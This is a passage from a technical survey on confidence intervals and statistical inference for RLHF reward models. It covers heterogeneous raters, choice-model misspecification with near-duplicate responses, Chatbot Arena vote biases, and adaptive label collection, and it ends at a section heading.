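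In the first two columns of scores, ordinary best-of-$N$ drops by 50 points as $N$ rises from 40 to 128, because a larger pool contains more answers that the learned reward overrates. The pessimistic scores drop by the same amount, although pessimism should prevent this. At $N=128$, pessimism gains 5.5 points over ordinary best-of-$N$, while the Wasserstein penalty alone gains 98, for a score of 342.

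One likely reason is that the penalty hardly varies between candidates. Zhu and colleagues measure uncertainty relative to a reference vector, because choices reveal only differences. Liu, Lu and Sun use the standard error of each reward, and the part common to all answers can dominate that error. Subtracting nearly the same amount from every candidate leaves the order almost unchanged. Another possible reason is that the overrated answers come from errors in the linear model, which standard errors don't measure. Liu, Lu and Sun's theorem that the loss shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ doesn't settle the matter, because with 2,048 features it requires a penalty of about 46 standard errors instead of 1.96.

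### Separate rewards for groups and individuals

If people want different things, it is more natural to model them with different reward functions. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) fit one reward model per group without knowing which raters belong to which group. Their algorithm assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts that rater's choices, refits each model on the raters assigned to it, and repeats. They then train the language model to maximise the reward of the worst-off group.

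In the experiments, GPT-4 simulated the raters. When two groups were the same size, a single reward model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. At a ratio of 10 to 1, it predicted 72% of the majority's choices and 42% of the minority's. The minority figure is worse than guessing, so a scale model would probably give that group a negative scale. With separate rewards, the algorithm sorted every rater correctly within four rounds.

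Chakraborty and colleagues don't derive confidence intervals. The usual formula wouldn't be valid after this kind of sorting because it treats the groups as known. A rater who prefers their own group's favourite 70% of the time and makes only five independent choices will end up in the wrong one of two groups 16% of the time. Sorting people by their choices also exaggerates the differences between the groups, because some raters join a group only through chance picks.

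Fan, Kwon and Zhu (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Ranking with Heterogeneous Preferences*, derive intervals for a fixed set of items, with a separate score for every user and item. One user's choices alone would give poor estimates of so many scores, so they assume that the items differ in a few hidden features and that each user's score is a smooth function of these features. The table of choice probabilities, with a row for each user and a column for each pair of items, is then approximately low rank, meaning that each row is close to a mixture of the same few patterns. The number of comparisons needed per user depends mainly on the number of patterns, not on the number of items.

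The method first estimates the probabilities $\hat P_{ik}$ for user $i$ and pair $k$ by least squares, with a penalty that favours low rank, and converts them to score differences $\hat m_{ik}$. The penalty biases these estimates. To remove the bias, Fan, Kwon and Zhu take one step towards the maximum of the likelihood for each pair that the user actually compared:

$$\hat m_{ik}+\frac{1}{p}\cdot\frac{y_{ik}-\hat P_{ik}}{\hat P_{ik}(1-\hat P_{ik})},$$

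where $y_{ik}$ is the outcome and $p$ is the share of pairs that users compare. One corrected value is extremely noisy, but the average over all users is approximately normal, which gives an interval for the group's mean preference. For an individual, the method projects the corrected table back onto a few patterns, so that other users' choices reduce the noise. A multiplier bootstrap then turns the score intervals into rank intervals.

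Fan, Kwon and Zhu tested this on 780 users and 40 videos from the Chinese app Kuaishou. They used how much of each video a user had watched, on a scale from 0 to 13, as the true score, and simulated choices for half of each user's 780 pairs. For the top five and bottom five videos, all the group intervals contained the true rank, with lengths from 0 to 6. The intervals for one randomly chosen user had lengths from 1 to 18. One of these misses the true rank, which is 33 when the interval is 34 to 38, although Fan, Kwon and Zhu say that these intervals also contain the true ranks. One miss is compatible with 95% coverage, but results for one user can't establish the coverage rate.

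The test was also fairly easy. Each simulated user made about 390 comparisons, against 28 per person in PRISM, and a one-level difference on the watching scale was enough to produce a 73% preference. The larger obstacle for RLHF is that the method needs many users to compare the same items, but most PRISM responses have a single rater.

It could, however, rank the 21 language models in PRISM, since the average participant rated 14 of them. Each pair of models has about 200 comparisons, which would give a standard error of roughly 0.14 for the average score difference between two evenly matched models, without adjusting for pairs from the same screen. Individual differences matter for this ranking. In the representative US sample, Kirk and colleagues found that even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a person's favourite among the four on the screen. But a participant's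 apparent preference for a model also depends on what they asked about. Zephyr-7b did well on controversial subjects and poorly in unguided conversations, so the estimated scores would reflect people's choice of topics as well as their preferences.

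## Near-identical responses and divided raters: when the choice model is wrong

Grouping judgments by rater corrects the width of an interval, and rater traits can explain some of the disagreement, but both steps keep the same choice formula. If no set of scores in that formula reproduces how people choose, the MLE still converges as the data grow, but we need to work out what it converges to.

### The best-fitting wrong model

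Let $q(A)$ be the share of judgments that use choice set $A$, and let $P^*(i\mid A)$ be the true probability that a rater picks $i$ from it. In large samples the MLE approaches the scores that maximise

$$\sum_A q(A)\sum_{i\in A}P^*(i\mid A)\,\log P_\theta(i\mid A).$$

This is the pseudo-true value, written $\theta^\dagger$ here. It belongs to the Plackett-Luce model closest to the truth, with distance measured by KL divergence and averaged over the choice sets. Setting the derivative for each item $m$ to zero gives

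$$\sum_{A\ni m}q(A)\,\big[P^*(m\mid A)-P_{\theta^\dagger}(m\mid A)\big]=0.$$

The fitted model therefore gets each item's total number of picks right, and its errors in individual choice sets cancel. Unless the model is correct, in which case every bracket is zero, $\theta^\dagger$ depends on the frequencies $q(A)$ with which raters saw each choice set.

If judgments are independent, an interval based on the sandwich variance contains the pseudo-true value in about 95% of large studies. But people who use the interval usually want a different quantity, such as how often people would prefer A to B if those were the only two responses, and the variance formula doesn't relate that quantity to the pseudo-true value.

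### A near-copy on the screen

Suppose raters split evenly between responses A and B. The developer then adds A′, which differs from A by one comma. Raters who prefer A now choose between A and A′ at random, so the picks become 25% A, 25% A′ and 50% B. From 1,000 labels, B's fitted score exceeds A's by $\ln(500/250)=0.693$, with a standard error of $\sqrt{1/500+1/250}=0.077$. The 95% interval runs from 0.541 to 0.845, although the pairwise difference is zero. With 10,000 labels, it would run from 0.65 to 0.74.

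The sandwich variance gives the same interval. Three scores can reproduce the three shares exactly, so this dataset shows no sign of misfit. The misfit appears only when other raters compare A and B without the copy. If a share $f$ of the judgments compare only A and B and the rest also include A′, the fitted difference converges to $\ln\frac{2}{1+f}$, which is 0.288 when $f = 1/2$. The estimate thus depends on how often the developer's sampling produced a near-copy, which is unrelated to people's preferences.

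The label format matters too. Suppose raters rank all three responses and always put the two copies next to each other, in random order.

| Labels and fit | Limit of B minus A |
|---|---|
| Pairs of A and B | 0 |
| Top choice of three | 0.693 |
| Top choice of three, split into pairs | 0.693 |
| Full ranking, Plackett-Luce | −0.248 |
| Full ranking, split into pairs | 0 |

The same raters' preferences can put B above, below or level with A, depending on how their choices are collected and fitted. The Plackett-Luce fit to rankings favours A because everyone who puts one copy of A first also puts the other copy ahead of B, and the model treats that second pick as new evidence. Splitting the rankings into pairs gives the correct answer here.

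### When the majority's favourite gets the lower reward

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) argue in *RLHF and IIA* that language makes this problem unavoidable, because almost any message has others that are virtually equivalent. Their example is a program that guesses a person's favourite pet. If "dog" and "cat" are equally popular, the logit model gives each a probability of 1/2. Adding "feline" lowers each to 1/3, though a synonym for "cat" shouldn't make anyone less likely to choose "dog".

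They then consider two kinds of people, each indifferent among all messages of the kind they like. If 60% of people like the first kind of message and 40% like the second, and a choice set has two messages of the first kind and one of the second, the picks split 30%, 30% and 40%. The fitted reward of the less popular kind is therefore higher by $\ln(4/3)=0.29$. With one message of each kind, that reward would be lower by 0.41.

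Their Proposition 4 says when this reversal occurs with randomly sampled messages. Let $\zeta$ be the probability that the language model writes the first kind, $p$ the share of people who like it, and $M$ the size of the choice sets. The first kind gets the lower reward if

$$p\;<\;\frac{\zeta-\zeta^M}{1-\zeta^M-(1-\zeta)^M}.$$

The right-hand side is the average share of first-kind responses in sets that contain both kinds. For pairs it is 1/2, so the kind that most people prefer gets the higher reward. For sets of four with $\zeta=0.8$ it is 0.66, so a first kind that 60% of people prefer gets the lower reward. The more often the language model writes the popular kind, the lower the reward for that kind.

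Under the proposition, the trained model's probability of writing the popular kind of response falls to zero as the dataset grows. This is partly because the objective multiplies the reward by the number of labels, so the KL penalty becomes relatively weaker as labels are added. With a fixed penalty, the policy would still move in the wrong direction, but the probability might not reach zero.

Xu and colleagues also trained a reward model, built on a small version of PaLM 2, on 800 choices for the prompt "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 gave short answers and GPT-4 gave more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the raters and was told to look for a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70% of the time. When each choice set had one answer from each model, the reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test pairs. When each set had one GPT-3.5 answer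 and three GPT-4 answers, accuracy fell below 50%, because the three informative answers split 70% of the picks, about 23% each, while the short answer got 30%.

The experiment uses one prompt, simulated raters and a deliberately lopsided design, so it shows that the failure can persist in a real neural network, but not how common it is. Xu and colleagues suggest that converting such choices to pairs might be more robust. The table shows that this works for rankings but not for top choices, because B still wins twice as many of their recorded comparisons as A does.

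### Near-copies in human votes

Human data show a milder version of the effect. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, studied 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous language models. If one score per model were enough to predict votes, two models' results against common opponents would determine how often one beats the other. Direct votes between related models were more one-sided than those results implied. Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes, but their results against other models implied 60.3%, a gap of about eight standard errors.

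Their model multiplies the score difference by a factor $k$ that depends on how closely two models are related, with $k=1$ for unrelated models.

| Relation | Multiplier, 2023–24 votes | 95% interval | Multiplier, 2025 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.20 to 1.76 | 1.24 |
| Sizes of one generation | 1.26 | 1.14 to 1.34 | 1.15 |
| Same company | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.19 | 1.17 |

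This pattern may arise because similar answers share most of their random disturbance. A rater who dislikes the style of one dislikes the style of both, so the comparison depends on the few details that differ. The first multiplier drops to 1.21 when the model includes all ties. The 2025 figures come from a much smaller dataset, where each interval on its own reaches or nearly reaches 1.

Pairwise votes cannot test IIA directly, since the choice set never changes. Bakshi and colleagues tested it by having language models judge three answers. Adding a near-copy of one answer took votes mostly from that answer, shifting the log-odds by 0.10 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.16). The effect was smaller within single prompts and clear for only two of the four judges. For comparison, the exact copy in the example shifts the log-odds by 0.69.

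Even a bias of 0.10 makes coverage very poor in a large study. With three about equally popular responses and 600 top choices, the standard error of a score difference is 0.10, and a nominal 95% interval with that bias covers the pairwise difference 83% of the time. With 6,700 top choices, the standard error falls to 0.03 and coverage falls to 8%.

Whether reward models are affected to the same degree is unknown. An arena score is a language model's average over prompts, while a reward model scores individual responses. Bakshi and colleagues call the extension to reward models a hypothesis, but note that many preference pairs are two responses sampled from the same model and so are very closely related.

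### Raters who want different things

The estimand can depend on the label format even when no responses are near-copies. Suppose 51% of raters always rank three responses A, B, C and the other 49% always rank them B, C, A.

If raters pick the best of all three, A gets 51% and B gets 49%, so A's score is higher than B's by $\ln(51/49)=0.04$. Nobody picks C, so its estimate diverges, but this doesn't affect the other two. If they instead judge equally many of each pair, A beats B 51% of the time, A beats C 51% of the time and B always beats C. The Bradley-Terry model can't match all three figures. Its best fit puts B above A by 0.71 and A above C by 0.80, which implies that 67% of people prefer B to A, when only 49% do.

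With 100,000 labels of each type, the interval from top choices has A ahead of B by 0.028 to 0.052. The interval from pairs, computed with the sandwich variance, has B ahead by 0.69 to 0.73. Each interval is accurate for its own pseudo-true value, so more labels would narrow both intervals without resolving the disagreement.

Both answers are calculated correctly. A narrowly wins every head-to-head vote, while B has the higher average win rate, at 74.5% against 51%. Reasonable people could want a reward model to follow either criterion. However, B's advantage depends on C, because without C the pairs would also favour A.

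*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that the pairwise result is general. It uses "hidden context" to mean anything that influences a judgment but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, mood or instructions. If the data contain every pair equally often and each item can have its own score, the Bradley-Terry fit orders the items by their average win rate, a rule voting theorists call the Borda count. As *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out, this rule can rank another option above one that beats every other head to head, as it does with A here.

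The average win rate also doesn't measure how strongly people prefer one response to another. In an example by Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users come from high-income families. These users would slightly prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students, but the information matters greatly to those students. The learned reward steers the chatbot away from the grant. Siththaranjan and colleagues' Theorem 3.4 shows that no algorithm can recover average utility from comparisons in general, even with unlimited data, because a comparison records which item a person preferred but not by how much. However, if the disturbances from hidden context are independent and have the same distribution for every item, the fit generally does order items by average utility.

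They tested the idea on HH, the Anthropic dataset in which some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The reward model has no information about which criterion a rater used. To measure the effect, they trained models that output a mean and a variance for each response instead of a single score. The $r^2$ in the table is the share of the variation in utility that the responses themselves explain. The jailbreak rate is how often, on prompts designed to elicit harm, an ordinary reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one.

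| Training labels | $r^2$ | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.89 | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 0.77 | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 0.53 | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The drop to 0.53 shows that the method can detect a conflict that nobody labelled. A second version outputs probabilities for a fixed list of possible utilities. Scoring each response by the bottom 1% of this distribution, instead of its mean, cut that version's jailbreak rate from 32.1% to 13.4% with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness.

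These distributions describe disagreement among judgments, so they aren't confidence intervals and wouldn't narrow with more labels.

### Preferences that run in a circle

*Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) works through the classic case in which three groups of equal size rank A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Two thirds of people then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, so the majority preferences form a cycle. According to *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025), a reward function can match the majority on every pair if and only if there is no such cycle.

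Suppose raters prefer response A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by a two-to-one majority. A Bradley-Terry model fit to the same number of judgments for each pair gives all three responses the same score. With 1,000 judgments per pair, the interval for each score difference extends about 0.10 to either side of zero. This looks like precise evidence that people are indifferent, even though raters are not evenly split on any pair.

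It is unclear how often human raters produce such cycles. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports intransitive preferences in 10.8% of cases overall for Llama-3-8B as a judge, but a language model's inconsistency may not resemble a crowd's. Bakshi and colleagues found that, in the Arena votes, models that allow cycles predicted new results hardly better than ordinary scores did. This suggests that cycles are a minor problem for comparing whole language models, whose scores average over many prompts, but it is weaker evidence about responses to a single divisive question.

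### Position, length and screens with no good answer

Raters might also favour whichever response comes first. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) found that the first answer won 49.94% of 137,293 decisive votes on a French government website. The sampling error is about 0.3 percentage points, so any position effect in these pairs is tiny. Where there is a position effect, randomising the order stops it from favouring any response, but the effect still pulls the estimated differences slightly towards zero.

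Length and formatting were more clearly associated with winning. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rival had 8.3% higher odds of winning (95% interval 5.7% to 10.6%), and one with more bold text had 11.0% higher odds, after adjustment for the other measured features and the model that wrote the answer. These intervals treat all votes as independent, so they are probably too narrow. The full adjustment moved 36 of 116 language models by at least ten ranks.

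A longer answer may win because it is padded or because it is more complete, so the adjusted ranking may not be the right one. Comparisons with outside benchmarks didn't show that the adjusted rankings measured ability better, and Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both the adjusted and unadjusted rankings. The unadjusted ranking estimates preference for answers as written, while the adjusted ranking estimates preference at equal length and formatting, so a developer can't use the confidence intervals to choose between them.

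A forced choice also hides when a rater thinks all the answers are bad. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed Arena votes in which visitors could say that both answers were bad, and they did so in 17.1% of them. In the smaller *RSI Arena* (2026), voters said this in 129 of 1,291 votes and declared a tie in another 159. A best-of-four screen without that option records each such judgment as an ordinary win. *HelpSteer3-Preference* let its raters mark both responses as invalid, but only for egregious failures.

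The opposite case may be more common. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysian participants to accept or reject each of three responses to prompts about local issues. In 70.1% of 321 judgments they accepted more than one, and in 1.9% they rejected all three. Raters accepted the responses in position A 66% of the time and those in position C 60%. Keeping only the most accepted response for each prompt can turn a small difference in acceptability like this into a large difference in wins. Here, A won 57 times and C 14 times, though part of that gap may come from tie-breaking, since 44 of the 107 prompts had no unique winner and the rule for choosing one was arbitrary.

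Estimated scores also depend on how undecided raters answer when they must choose. In simulations, *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) found that coin-flip answers did not bias the learned preferences in either direction, and that forced answers reduced the quality of later decisions only slightly on average. But coin flips shrink the differences between scores: if raters flip a coin on 20% of screens regardless of the responses, a true difference of 1.0 appears as 0.78. Dropping undecided votes exaggerates the differences instead, because ties are concentrated in close comparisons, as Lee reports, with a median share of 21.1% among near-even Arena pairs.

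One remedy is to add "none of these" as an option with a score of zero. The choice probabilities become

$$P(i\mid A)=\frac{e^{\theta_i}}{1+\sum_{k\in A}e^{\theta_k}},\qquad P(\text{none}\mid A)=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{k\in A}e^{\theta_k}}.$$

This also fixes the additive constant that ordinary choices leave undetermined, so an interval for a single score now shows how the response compares with the raters' threshold for acceptance. However, IIA must now hold for "none" as well, and all raters must share one threshold.

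### Testing the choice model

Varying the choice set tests IIA directly. In the example with the near-copy, suppose 1,000 raters see A and B alone and another 1,000 see all three. The log-odds between A and B are 0 in the first format and 0.693 in the second, the standard error of their difference is 0.10, and the test easily rejects IIA. Detecting a shift of 0.10 with 80% power would take about 7,800 labels in each format. Raters must be assigned to formats at random, or a difference between the groups could look like a failure of IIA.

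Most RLHF screens are judged by only one rater, so the test has to use the reward model. A developer can fit the weights separately to screens with and without near-identical responses and compare the two sets of weights. The screens without near-identical responses must have been shown to raters that way, because deleting A′ from the records afterwards leaves 250 picks for A and 500 for B, and the fitted difference remains 0.693.

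Another way to test the choice model is to fit it to some set sizes and predict the choices at a held-out size. If the model is fitted to pairs drawn from A, A′ and B, all of which split evenly, it predicts that B will be picked 333 times in 1,000 choices among the three. The actual count of 500 is 11 standard deviations from that prediction. The Jester rankings failed an informal version of this test, since two jokes had different rank intervals for different set sizes.

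When items recur in pairwise data, we can compare the log-odds from direct votes with those implied by common opponents. The Bradley-Terry model predicts a slope of 1. Bakshi and colleagues found a slope of 0.99 for unrelated models and 1.28 for versions of the same model. They also found more variation in the votes than independent choices would produce. A test that ignores this dependence rejects too often, so it needs to group votes by rater, as the intervals do. After a rough correction, their likelihood-ratio statistic against a single score per model fell from 177.6 to 104, which is still overwhelming evidence.

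### What a richer model costs

The nested logit puts similar responses in a group, or nest, with a parameter $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. At $\lambda=1$ it reduces to Plackett-Luce, and as $\lambda$ approaches 0 the members of a nest behave like exact copies. With A and A′ in one nest and equal scores for both, the model gives

$$P(B)=\frac{e^{\theta_B}}{e^{\theta_B}+2^{\lambda}e^{\theta_A}}.$$

The picks of 25%, 25% and 50% then imply $\theta_B-\theta_A=\lambda\ln2$. Depending on $\lambda$, any difference from 0 to 0.693 fits these picks perfectly, and more labels from the same screen wouldn't narrow that range. Plackett-Luce gets its narrow interval by assuming that $\lambda$ is 1. To estimate $\lambda$, the developer needs screens without the copy and has to decide in advance which responses belong together.

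For two responses from the same nest, $\lambda=1/k$, so the multiplier $k=1.37$ for versions of one model corresponds to $\lambda=0.73$. If the nested logit also held for larger sets, adding a near-copy would shift the log-odds by $(1-\lambda)\ln2=0.19$, the same order of magnitude as the 0.10 from the language-model judges. Ordinary scores left the odds between related models about 9% too close to even. Bakshi and colleagues' correction, which adds four to six parameters, roughly halved that error. Its gains in head-to-head odds on later releases were too small to establish.

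The mixed logit instead lets the reward weights vary between people and averages the choice probabilities over that variation. It can represent both near-copies and divided raters. But single comparisons from anonymous raters contain little information about the distribution of tastes, and Bakshi and colleagues cite a proof that pairwise data can't identify the full pattern of correlations between options. The developer needs larger choice sets, several judgments from each identifiable rater, or an assumption about the distribution's shape. Someone also has to decide how to combine the model's many reward functions into one.

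General preference models replace scores with a learned probability for each pair, which allows cycles. Without further structure, 60 items require 1,770 free probabilities instead of 59 score differences. Using fewer parameters restricts the preferences a model can represent. In synthetic tests with deliberate cycles, *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) found that a two-dimensional version failed to capture the cycles. Without scores, confidence intervals can only be given for win probabilities, and a model of pairs doesn't predict what raters would pick from four responses.

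An easier option is to keep the simple model and state explicitly what its scores estimate. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) defines the Bradley-Terry scores as the least-squares approximation to the true pairwise log-odds, with equal weight for each pair. Unlike the MLE's limit, this target doesn't change when some pairs get more judgments than others. It requires a reliable estimate of every pair's probability and a rule for probabilities near 0 or 1, whose log-odds are unbounded. A developer could also report an average win rate against a named list of opponents, which requires no scores.

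### Is the right order enough?

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) defends reward models differently. It argues that a model used to choose the best of several responses doesn't have to predict choice probabilities correctly. It only has to put the responses in the right order, and any increasing transformation of the true reward does that. The paper calls this goal order consistency and shows that a simple classifier, trained to predict whether a response won, can pursue it as well as the Bradley-Terry model can.

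In the Arena results, multipliers as high as 1.37 made the predicted odds wrong, but correcting for them barely changed the order of the leaderboard. That kind of misspecification may be harmless for a developer who only wants to pick a winner.

The argument assumes that there is a single true reward and that raters agree with it at least half the time, and more often when the reward gap between two responses is larger. The divided raters violate this condition. The majority order is A, B, C, so the gap between A and C should be larger than the gap between B and C, and raters should prefer A to C at least as often as they prefer B to C. Instead, they prefer A to C 51% of the time and B to C 100% of the time. The condition also covers only pairs, so it does not rule out the reversal that Xu and colleagues found with larger sets.

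Ranking the responses correctly isn't enough to make an interval for a reward gap meaningful. Rewards of 0, 1 and 2 put three responses in the same order as rewards of 0, 1 and 10, but the gap between the best two is 1 in the first case and 9 in the second. If any increasing transformation of the rewards is acceptable, only the sign of the gap has meaning, not its size. An interval above zero supports a claim about order only if the pseudo-true difference has the correct sign.

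Some uses of a reward model depend on the size of the rewards as well as their order. With a KL penalty of $\beta=1$, training multiplies the odds of the best response over the second-best by 2.7 in the first case and by about 8,100 in the second. Pessimistic selection also depends on reward size, so stretching part of the scale can change which response it picks.

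## Labels collected while the language model changes

When the choice model is wrong, the MLE's target depends on which choice sets raters saw, and in RLHF the mix of choice sets usually changes. Developers collect labels over weeks or months, during which they retrain the language model and use earlier labels to decide what to show next. Raters' tastes may also shift. These three changes affect a confidence interval in different ways, though all are called "non-stationarity".

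| What changes | What the MLE converges to | Ordinary large-sample interval |
|---|---|---|
| The responses on the screen | The true scores if the choice model is right, otherwise a value that depends on the mix of responses | Valid for that value, with the sandwich variance if the model is wrong |
| The choice of screens, which now depends on earlier labels | The true scores, if the choice model is right and information about every option keeps growing | Valid only if the amount of information becomes predictable |
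| The raters' standards | A blend of old and new preferences | Valid for the blend, not for current preferences |

### New responses, old labels

As training changes a policy, its responses become less like the ones raters judged. Ziegler and colleagues tested how much this matters by comparing offline and online label collection. In the offline version, all labels were for responses from the original language model. In the online version, raters kept receiving new responses from the policy during its two million training episodes. The reward model was retrained 19 times, each time with a newly initialized output layer and all the labels collected so far. Their schedule called for three quarters of the additional labels to be collected in the first half of training.

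On the TL;DR summaries, raters preferred the online policy 71% of the time, and the offline policy often wrote inaccurate summaries. On the style tasks, with 5,000 labels each, online collection made no clear difference (50% for sentiment and 52% for descriptiveness).

The TL;DR result suggests that a reward model fitted to old responses made serious mistakes on new ones. Nobody computed a confidence interval, so we don't know whether it would have been wide enough to show that the scores were unreliable, or narrow and wrong.

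Suppose a response of $z$ hundred words has a true reward of $z-z^2/4$, which peaks at 200 words, while the reward model is linear in $z$. If the lengths of the old responses are spread evenly from 0 to 100 words, the fitted slope is about 0.75. After 10,000 comparisons, the model scores a 300-word response 1.5 points above a 100-word one, with an interval from 1.3 to 1.7, even though their true rewards are equal.

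If half the labels instead come from responses of up to 300 words, the slope drops to about 0.3 and the estimated lead to 0.6. The new labels help, but they also change the pseudo-true value, so the intervals from the old labels and from the mixed labels are for different quantities.

### When earlier picks decide the next screen

Online collection also makes the choice sets depend on earlier picks, because those picks trained the policy that writes the new responses. The probability of the whole record is now

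$$\prod_l P(A_l\mid \text{past})\;P_\theta(c_l\mid A_l).$$

If the selection rule uses only the recorded past, the first factor doesn't contain $\theta$. The likelihood therefore has its maximum at the same place as before, and the MLE needs no correction.

The normal approximation is harder to justify. At the true weights, each judgment's contribution to the gradient has mean zero, whatever happened earlier and whichever set the rule selected, so the running total is a martingale. The martingale central limit theorem has two main conditions. No single judgment may dominate the total, and the accumulated information, divided by its typical size, must approach a fixed matrix. The law of large numbers ensures the second condition when judgments are independent, but under adaptive selection it needs a separate proof, because raters' earlier picks influence which sets they see later.

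A rule that stops showing some options can even make the estimated scores inconsistent. Suppose a developer compares an item with a precisely measured reference and drops the item once its 95% interval lies entirely below the reference. If the two are equally good and the developer makes ten equally spaced checks, the item is wrongly dropped in about 10% of studies. Its interval misses the true value in all of those studies, and collecting more labels can't correct the error because none of them involve the item. Every option therefore needs a high enough chance of appearing that the information about it grows without limit.

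This isn't always enough for a normal limit. Suppose two items are exactly equal and the rule shows the current leader 90% of the time. The lead depends on luck, so each item's share of the judgments doesn't approach a fixed number. An item that was lucky early also gets more judgments, so the size of the error is related to the amount of information. The estimates still converge, but their standardised errors aren't normal.

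### A selection rule with proven intervals

Lu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Online Uncertainty-Aware Preference Learning for Human Feedback*, prove that the information does settle down for one adaptive rule. Their items are language models. Model $i$ has its own weight vector $\theta_i$, and its score on a prompt with features $x$ is $x^\top\theta_i$. For each new prompt, the rule chooses two models to compare:

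1. Until a fixed time $T_0$, pick a random pair with probability $1/t^\alpha$ at step $t$, where $\alpha$ is between 0 and ½.
2. Otherwise, pick the model with the highest estimated score for this prompt, and draw its opponent at random from the models it may be compared with.
3. After $T_0$, always use the second method.
4. Refit all the weights to all the labels after every step.

Choosing the opponent at random keeps weaker models in the comparisons after $T_0$. If the rule paired the two highest scorers instead, a model that scored low early by chance could stop being compared.

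The theorem assumes that prompt features are bounded and vary in every direction, and that the models' weights aren't too far apart. Each model must be the best choice for a non-negligible share of prompts. Finally, the probability that the best model leads by less than $\delta$ must be at most proportional to $\delta$, so near-ties are rare. This last condition excludes the two identical items in the earlier example.

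The proof uses these conditions to show that the rule eventually behaves almost as if it knew the truth. The early random pairs give roughly correct scores. With roughly correct scores, the rule chooses the wrong "best" model only on prompts with a near-tie, and those are rare. The selection frequencies therefore approach those of a rule that knows the true scores, the information approaches a fixed matrix, and the martingale theorem applies. (The final estimate includes a one-step correction for the penalty used in the fit.)

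In 500 simulated datasets for each of two designs, with five and ten models, the intervals' coverage approached 95% as labels accumulated. The theorem doesn't cover these designs. For five models, it requires $T_0$ to be at least about 1.6 billion steps times an unknown constant, and the simulation used 200. As with the results for fixed items, the intervals seem to work under much milder conditions than the proof requires.

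Lu and colleagues also ranked five language models on 100 anatomy questions, with GPT-4 as the judge. They treated the fit to all available comparisons as the truth, so this experiment can't reveal an error in the choice model, and they don't report the intervals' coverage for it. GPT-4o mini eventually led the other models on more than 95% of questions. This is hard to reconcile with the condition that each model is best on a fair share of prompts, though comparisons with random opponents still provide information about the weaker models.

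They leave top choices from larger sets to future work. The mean-zero property also holds for those choices, so the only step left is to prove that the information converges.

### Sampling to improve the policy

A developer may care less about ranking models than about training one. Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, choose response pairs that make the reward model accurate where the policy needs it. Half the time, both responses come from the current policy. The other half, one response comes from a version pushed slightly further from the reference model and the other from a version pulled slightly back. With $h$ for the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens, the two versions use

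$$h_\theta+\beta\,(h_\theta-h_{\text{ref}})\quad\text{and}\quad h_\theta-\beta\,(h_\theta-h_{\text{ref}}).$$

For an idealised form of this rule, the estimates are provably most precise in the directions that most affect the true objective. The estimates are asymptotically normal under any sampling distribution, with the information matrix from the linear model, but this result assumes that the distribution is fixed and the reward model is correct.

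In practice, the policy changes as labels arrive. If a developer collects a whole round of labels from one version of the policy before retraining, the labels in that round are independent given the earlier rounds, apart from dependence between labels from the same rater. An ordinary confidence interval computed from the latest round alone is then valid under the usual assumptions. Pooling all the rounds gives a more precise estimate but requires the martingale conditions.

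The experiments trained Llama-3.1-8B with another reward model in place of human raters. With labels collected in rounds, the method reached an average reward of −9.80 at a KL divergence of 25.0, compared with −10.16 at 35.2 for ordinary sampling. These results support the sampling rule but don't test the coverage of the confidence intervals.

### Looking at the results more than once

A developer who monitors collection usually computes an interval after each batch. Each interval has 95% coverage, but the chance that at least one of them misses the true value is 14% for five equally spaced looks, 19% for ten and 37% for a hundred. If the true value is zero, these are also the chances that a developer who stops as soon as an interval excludes zero will wrongly find a difference.

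An interval can stay valid at every look. Before each judgment, let $Q(c\mid A,\text{past})$ be a prediction of the pick, made by averaging the choice formula over all plausible scores in proportion to how well they fit the picks so far. For any candidate scores $\theta$, compute

$$R_t(\theta)=\prod_{l\le t}\frac{Q(c_l\mid A_l,\text{past})}{P_\theta(c_l\mid A_l)}.$$

At the true scores, the next factor in $R_t$ has expected value $\sum_c P_\theta(c)\,Q(c)/P_\theta(c)=1$. So $R_t$ is a non-negative martingale that starts at 1, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The scores with $R_t(\theta)<20$ therefore form a 95% confidence set that is valid at all steps simultaneously. This holds for top choices from sets of any size and for any selection rule that uses only past data, but it assumes that the choice model is correct and that preferences are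 stable.

Intervals that allow for repeated looks at the data are wider than ordinary ones. If 60 of 100 raters prefer A to B, the ordinary interval for the share who prefer A is 50.4% to 69.6%. With all shares equally plausible at the start, the interval that allows for repeated looks is 44% to 75%. This interval includes 50%, so it no longer establishes that A is better.

### Intervals on a public leaderboard

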